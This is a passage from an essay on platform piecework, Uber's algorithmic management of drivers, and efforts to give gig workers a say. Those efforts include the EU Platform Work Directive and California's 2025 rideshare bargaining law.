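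This would have tested the paper's most practical idea, that better design can make up for the lack of a shared workplace. The 2017 paper is the only publication on the project's page, and it reports no fieldwork or new platform. The page may be incomplete, so it is unclear whether the team finished either.

### Whether piecework is the right comparison

The authors knew that the comparison was imperfect, because people online often contribute once and never return, which was less common in a factory, and because social policy had advanced since the early 1900s. They hoped to narrow down the likely futures, and thought outcomes would be good in some places and bad in others. For example, rich countries might get flexible online careers while poorer ones got a scattered, low-paid workforce.

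Pay in wartime factories is a poor guide to pay in crowd work. IZA World of Labor reported that British engineering workers on piecework earned on average 16% more per hour than those on time rates between 1926 and 1942. Hart and Roberts noted that employers also guaranteed pieceworkers the basic hourly rate, so firms lost money on slow days too. Mechanical Turk workers are independent contractors with no guaranteed wage, so they bear the whole loss when tasks run out.

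Dubal's comparison with garment work in American tenements fits better. In the late 19th and early 20th centuries, manufacturers sent clothing to immigrant women to finish at home. The women worked eight to ten hours a day for about half what women in factories earned. One Mechanical Turk worker told Dubal about earning roughly $5 an hour when tasks were available and waking at night to look for more.

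The economist Jim Stanford (2017), in *Historical and Theoretical Perspectives on the Resurgence of Gig Work*, went back further, to the "putting-out" system of early capitalism. Merchants supplied materials to people who worked at home with their own tools, paid them by the piece and promised them no further work. Stanford argued that digital coordination is the only new feature of platform work, and that employers' power explains the return of this kind of work as much as technology does. Taxi companies, for example, can let passengers book through an app without turning their drivers into contractors.

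These accounts also suggest different ways that piecework on platforms could end. If piecework declined because it no longer suited production, platforms may drop it once quality matters enough. Dubal instead credited labor struggles and minimum-wage law with largely ending American garment homework. That explanation seems more relevant to Mechanical Turk, where clients lose little from the hours that workers waste. Piecework also persists in Asia and Latin America, where, according to IZA World of Labor, home-based workers produce 60% of women's and children's clothing at very low piece rates. This is close to the divided future that Alkhatib and colleagues described.

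### Experts who train AI models

Toxtli and colleagues noted in 2021 that clients commonly used crowd work to train machine-learning systems. AI developers now also hire specialists, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, to write examples for models and grade the models' answers.

This supports the prediction that on-demand work would reach many more kinds of expertise. Grading a legal argument is also more complex than labeling images, because it takes legal training. But evaluation is still a problem, because the developer needs some way to tell whether the grader is right. Airy could compare two people's answers to the same sum, whereas two good lawyers may disagree about an argument without either having made a mistake.

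The prediction about narrow expertise gets less support. A doctor who grades medical answers has trained for a whole profession, so hiring one resembles the railway's use of skilled engineers more than the wartime training of women for single tasks. A platform that taught people without medical degrees to check one kind of answer, such as drug doses, would be better evidence. The method of payment also matters, because a specialist paid by the hour is not doing piecework.

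## Management by software and how workers could gain a say

Platforms that pay by the task mostly use software to decide who gets each task, at what price, and what happens to someone who does it badly. Contributors to the 2015 essays disagreed about whether this made people freer than they would be under an ordinary boss.

### The case for platforms

In *Independence and Flexibility*, Travis Kalanick argued that Uber let drivers decide when, where and for how long to work, a freedom employers rarely offered. He cited research showing that half of hourly workers had no say over their schedules. An Uber driver could turn off the app to visit an elderly parent without asking permission. Kalanick presented drivers' earnings mainly as a supplement of perhaps $1,000 to $3,000 a year, which would matter in a country where 47% of people would struggle to pay an unexpected $400 bill.

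He wrote that nearly 90% of drivers gave independence as a major reason for working with Uber, and that three in four preferred it to a nine-to-five job. Uber had an interest in such results, but its critics also accepted that drivers liked the flexibility. Alex Rosenblat wrote that drivers did not necessarily want to be employees.

Kalanick also noted that half of drivers worked less than 10 hours a week. That figure counts drivers, not hours. If five people drive 5 hours a week and another five drive 40, the second group does almost 90% of the work. Full-time drivers also have the most to lose if the company cuts rates or closes their accounts.

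Some drivers thought the software was fairer than a human manager. One told Rosenblat it was better to have "100 managers" than one who might dislike your hair. This would be an advantage over the docks Levi described, where one hiring manager could turn a man away. On Uber, a single one-star rating among 499 five-star ratings lowered a driver's average by less than 0.01.

### How Uber managed drivers in 2015

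Rosenblat's essay, *For Uber Drivers, Data Is the Boss*, described how much control Uber kept over drivers who chose their own hours. The app drew drivers to busy areas with higher "surge" fares and offered some of them a guaranteed hourly minimum. To get the guarantee, drivers in effect had to work a shift. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) listed the typical conditions, which were to accept 90% of requests, complete a trip every hour, stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour and keep a high rating.

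Uber also tracked how often drivers accepted and canceled rides. Drivers had about 15 seconds to respond to a request and could not see the destination or the fare. In Savannah, Georgia, a driver kept at most $3.20 of the $5 minimum fare after Uber's fee and commission, before paying for gas. One driver complained of traveling 15 minutes to take someone half a mile. Drivers who refused too many requests got automated warnings, and those who canceled unprofitable trips risked deactivation, which meant losing access to the app.

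Passengers rated each trip from one to five stars, and Uber averaged a driver's last 500 ratings. Drivers whose average fell below about 4.6 risked deactivation, though the cutoff varied by city. A driver with 201 four-star ratings and 299 fives would fall below 4.6, even though most passengers thought four was a good score.

Averaging protects a driver from one hostile passenger, but it cannot correct a mistake that many passengers share. Drivers said passengers also marked them down for surge prices, which Uber set, or for refusing to take too many passengers. Averaging protected drivers even less when Uber looked only at the last 50 ratings, as it sometimes did. If all the other ratings are fives, six one-star ratings bring an average of 50 ratings below 4.6, while an average of 500 would need 51.

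Drivers who wanted to dispute a rating had to send an email, and often got a stock reply. Some called the support staff "Uber's robots". The company did not answer Rosenblat's four requests for an interview or comment.

Rosenblat and Stark collected about 1,350 items from five online driver forums and other contacts with drivers between December 2014 and September 2015. They also interviewed seven drivers and examined the app's design and Uber's public statements. They cautioned that people who post on forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than other drivers. The emails and screenshots are good evidence of how the system worked, but the study cannot show how many drivers the system harmed. Because the essay came from the same research, the study doesn't independently confirm it.

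### Office work and crowd work

Michael Bernstein expected this kind of management to reach people with desk jobs. In *Working for the Machine*, he wrote that the computer was changing from a tool for doing work into a source of work. His group's software assembled a team of experts online who could turn a rough sketch into a working program in a day. He thought this frightened professionals because they were used to seeing only other people, such as assembly-line workers and truckers, controlled this way.

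Bernstein described how some drivers got around the software. The app assigned more distant pickups the longer they waited, so they switched their availability off and on to reset the distance. This could help an individual driver but didn't change the rule. Workers would have to act together to change the rules, and he admitted that his group's attempts to build software for this on Mechanical Turk had failed many times.

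Crowd workers did cooperate in other ways. Mary Gray's team surveyed thousands of them in the United States and India over two years and interviewed hundreds. In *Caring for the Crowdworker Going It Alone*, she reported that they told one another which jobs to consider, which clients to avoid and how to do tasks with incomplete instructions. In doing so, they did much of the recruitment and training that an employer would normally pay for. Many workers quit, partly because some never found these networks.

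Gray wanted platforms to support these networks and reward experienced workers for helping beginners. She also proposed an independent registry that would let people take their reputations between platforms. This could give workers some leverage, because someone with hundreds of good reviews on one site would no longer have to start from nothing on the next.

### Levi's argument about trust and strikes

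Sharing tips takes little effort, but to strike, workers must give up pay and trust that others will do the same. Levi argued in *A Future Like the Past* that this trust is harder to build among people who seldom meet or depend on one another. Without it they cannot credibly threaten to withhold their labor, which she considered the real source of workers' power. She also expected politicians to give them less attention, since they would have no organization to mobilize them and might not vote. Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi later used similar reasoning to predict that online workers would struggle to act collectively.

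Her comparison with the docks also gives some reason for hope, because the longshoremen went on to form unions. Insecure work does not rule out organizing, though working side by side helped the longshoremen.

One of Levi's suggestions was a digital hiring hall, a marketplace where employers would have to go to find workers and which the workers would use to control the supply of labor. A drivers' organization could then refuse to supply drivers to a company that cut its rates. This would work only if the company could not easily find drivers elsewhere. Levi acknowledged that it was not obvious how to achieve this when so many people were combining several part-time jobs.

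She thought workers first had to become a community of fate, whose members see their futures as bound together, and that this might be the hardest problem. A shared complaint is not enough to create one. A student who drives for one summer and a parent who drives 50 hours a week may both resent a rate cut, but the student can easily leave.

### Proposals for giving workers a say

Richard Trumka and Craig Becker wanted to rebuild US labor law. In *Labor Law Must Catch Up*, they argued that companies escaped it by moving jobs abroad or by restructuring so they could claim not to employ their workers. They described two failed reform bills. The first, in 1977, would have sped up the labor board's procedures and increased the remedies for violations. The second, in 2007, would have given workers a union once a majority signed up, and ensured them at least one contract. Both bills passed the House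 and had majority support in the Senate, but filibusters blocked them there.

Workers need political influence to pass such laws, and according to Levi, they lose that influence as unions decline. The measures Trumka and Becker described would have strengthened employees' rights without changing who counts as an employee, so they might have done little for Uber drivers.

Trebor Scholz and Nathan Schneider proposed platform cooperatives, online labor platforms owned and governed by the people who work through them. Scholz, in *The People's Uber*, wanted to copy the software behind the gig economy and put it under cooperative ownership. In *Owning What We Share*, Schneider imagined Mechanical Turk workers setting the rules for clients and deciding how much of the profit to pay themselves. Denver's Green Taxi cooperative already had its own app for hailing a cab.

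Cooperatives would give workers direct control of the algorithm, but they have to compete with platforms that already have the customers. Passengers prefer an app with many drivers, and drivers prefer one with many passengers. Scholz estimated that a ride service would need at least four apps, for passengers and drivers on two kinds of phone, and would have to update them constantly. Schneider explained that it is hard for cooperatives to raise money because venture capitalists buy control of a company and want fast growth, while a cooperative keeps control for its members. Scholz suggested serving local niches, or having cities require ride-hail companies to operate as cooperatives, but the second would take a great deal of political power.

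Rosenblat thought a third category of employment might develop for people who want to control their own schedules, and that it should reflect how much software controls their work. She also wanted drivers to be able to hold automated systems accountable and negotiate their rates. But companies could move existing employees into the new category to save money. Progressive Charlestown's *gig economy workers are real employees* (2016) argued that policymakers should begin by giving on-demand workers the full rights of employees.

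Gina Neff and Diane Bailey hoped to influence technology before it reached the workplace. Neff's *Empowering the Data-Driven Worker* describes a construction company that had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on 3-D models and databases. The builders had no computers on site, so their foreman printed the plans on a whiteboard where they could sketch problems and suggest solutions. Neff wanted designers to make more use of the knowledge of workers like these. Her research also shows that better tools have limits, since the 3-D models helped planners find where pipes and wiring would collide, but their solutions often had to go through a long approval process.

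In *Human Brains Should Make Choices About Artificial Ones*, Bailey proposed requiring companies to study how new AI would affect jobs before selling it. She and Paul Leonardi had found that structural engineers, who were legally liable for their buildings, resisted automating their analysis, while hardware engineers without that liability automated as much as they could. This suggests that law can shape how people use technology. An impact study would have less force if no regulator could act on it. Bailey also conceded that designers cannot fully predict how people will use what they make.

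### Whether transparency is enough

The proposals leave open whether workers mainly need to understand the software and have a fair way to challenge it, or also need the power to bargain over its rules. The experiences of two drivers Rosenblat and Stark interviewed help answer this question.

One Uber driver lost about half his pay for a trip after a passenger complained that he had taken an inefficient route. Uber restored the money after he sent dash-cam footage showing that the passenger had given him turn-by-turn directions. To recover the pay, he needed evidence and someone to review it, but not a union.

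The other driver learned from new terms and conditions that Uber's commission on its service for larger vehicles had risen from 20% to 28%. On $100 of fares, a driver's share would fall from $80 to $72, a 10% pay cut. He had read the terms and asked Uber to explain the increase, but he still had to accept the new terms before he could drive.

Transparency and review can correct mistakes, but they do much less to change a rule that works as the company intended. Solow's point about bargaining power applies here, because knowing the commission does not give a driver a larger share of the fare. Some information is useful only to workers who have the right to act on it. If Uber showed drivers the destination in advance, they could avoid trips that lose money, provided the company did not punish them for refusing.

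Design can also weaken workers' bargaining power. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalized couriers with a system that reduced their access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. Under such a system, a striker risks future work as well as the day's pay. US law gives employers a good deal of freedom to build such systems. In *The Law and Political Economy of Workplace Technological Change*, Rogers (2020) argued that it lets them collect workplace data and introduce new technology, typically regardless of what workers want.

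### Europe's rules for platforms

The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive requires transparency and strengthens workers' legal rights. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explained in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that the directive presumes people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Companies must also consult workers' representatives before changing these systems and provide a private channel where workers can organize.

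Human review of decisions made by software could matter a great deal. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. But reviewers need enough time and authority to overrule the software. Uber already had human support staff in 2015, and drivers complained of scripted replies.

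Simet and Bacciarelli cited a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the minimum wage. Explaining the algorithm to these workers would not raise their pay, but employee status could entitle them to the minimum wage.

Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Unions warned that other countries planned to weaken existing labor laws, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. It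 is too early to know how well the directive works, even in the countries that met the deadline.

Regulators have other ways to act. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

The directive also covers only platform work, although ordinary companies now use software to manage people too. The OECD has surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in countries including France, Germany and Japan about the practice, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026).

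### California's drivers' union

California has gone further on bargaining than on rules for software. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The same month, he signed AB 1340, which lets ride-hail drivers bargain collectively while remaining independent contractors. There is no evidence that the CASBS project influenced either bill or the European directive.

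AB 1340 deals directly with the problem of dispersed workers. As Wolverton (2026) reported in *SEIU-backed group takes big step in unionizing Uber, Lyft drivers*, an organization that shows support from 10% of active drivers receives the names and contact details of all active drivers from the state. With 30% it can become their recognized union. Organizers once met workers at the factory gate, and the list partly replaces that by letting them reach drivers who have never met each other.

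The California Gig Workers Union got the list in June 2026 and reached 30% by August. The state labor board has since recognized it, according to Leathley (2026) in *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*. Transparency was one of the things drivers wanted to bargain for. They had complained about not knowing how the companies calculated their pay, as well as about low pay and gas prices, according to Buhl (2026) in *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push*.

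These events count against the bleakest reading of Levi's essay, since drivers who rarely meet did organize, and legislators gave them bargaining rights before they had a recognized union. But the state branch of the Service Employees International Union helped the drivers, so they may have benefited from power that other workers had built in more traditional ways. Meeting a 30% threshold also takes much less solidarity than a strike would. Aere (2026) reported in *California Uber, Lyft drivers set to form union* that some San Diego drivers did not support the union.

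*California Uber, Lyft drivers win union recognition* (Turner, 2026) reports that Uber welcomed the law as a compromise that gave drivers representation while preserving their "independence and flexibility". Uber now accepts, at least publicly, that drivers can bargain collectively and keep the freedom Kalanick praised. The arrangement resembles Rosenblat's third category, because drivers gain a right usually reserved for employees without becoming employees. Illinois and Massachusetts have passed similar laws, and Massachusetts certified the first ride-hail union in May 2026, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Three States Pass Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (2026).

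Recognition lets the California union negotiate but does not guarantee an agreement. Kreidler (2026) pointed out in *CA Rideshare Drivers Are Set for Union Certification* that Amazon and Starbucks had so far kept their unionized workers from reaching a first contract. The 2007 bill that Trumka and Becker supported was meant to stop employers from doing this.
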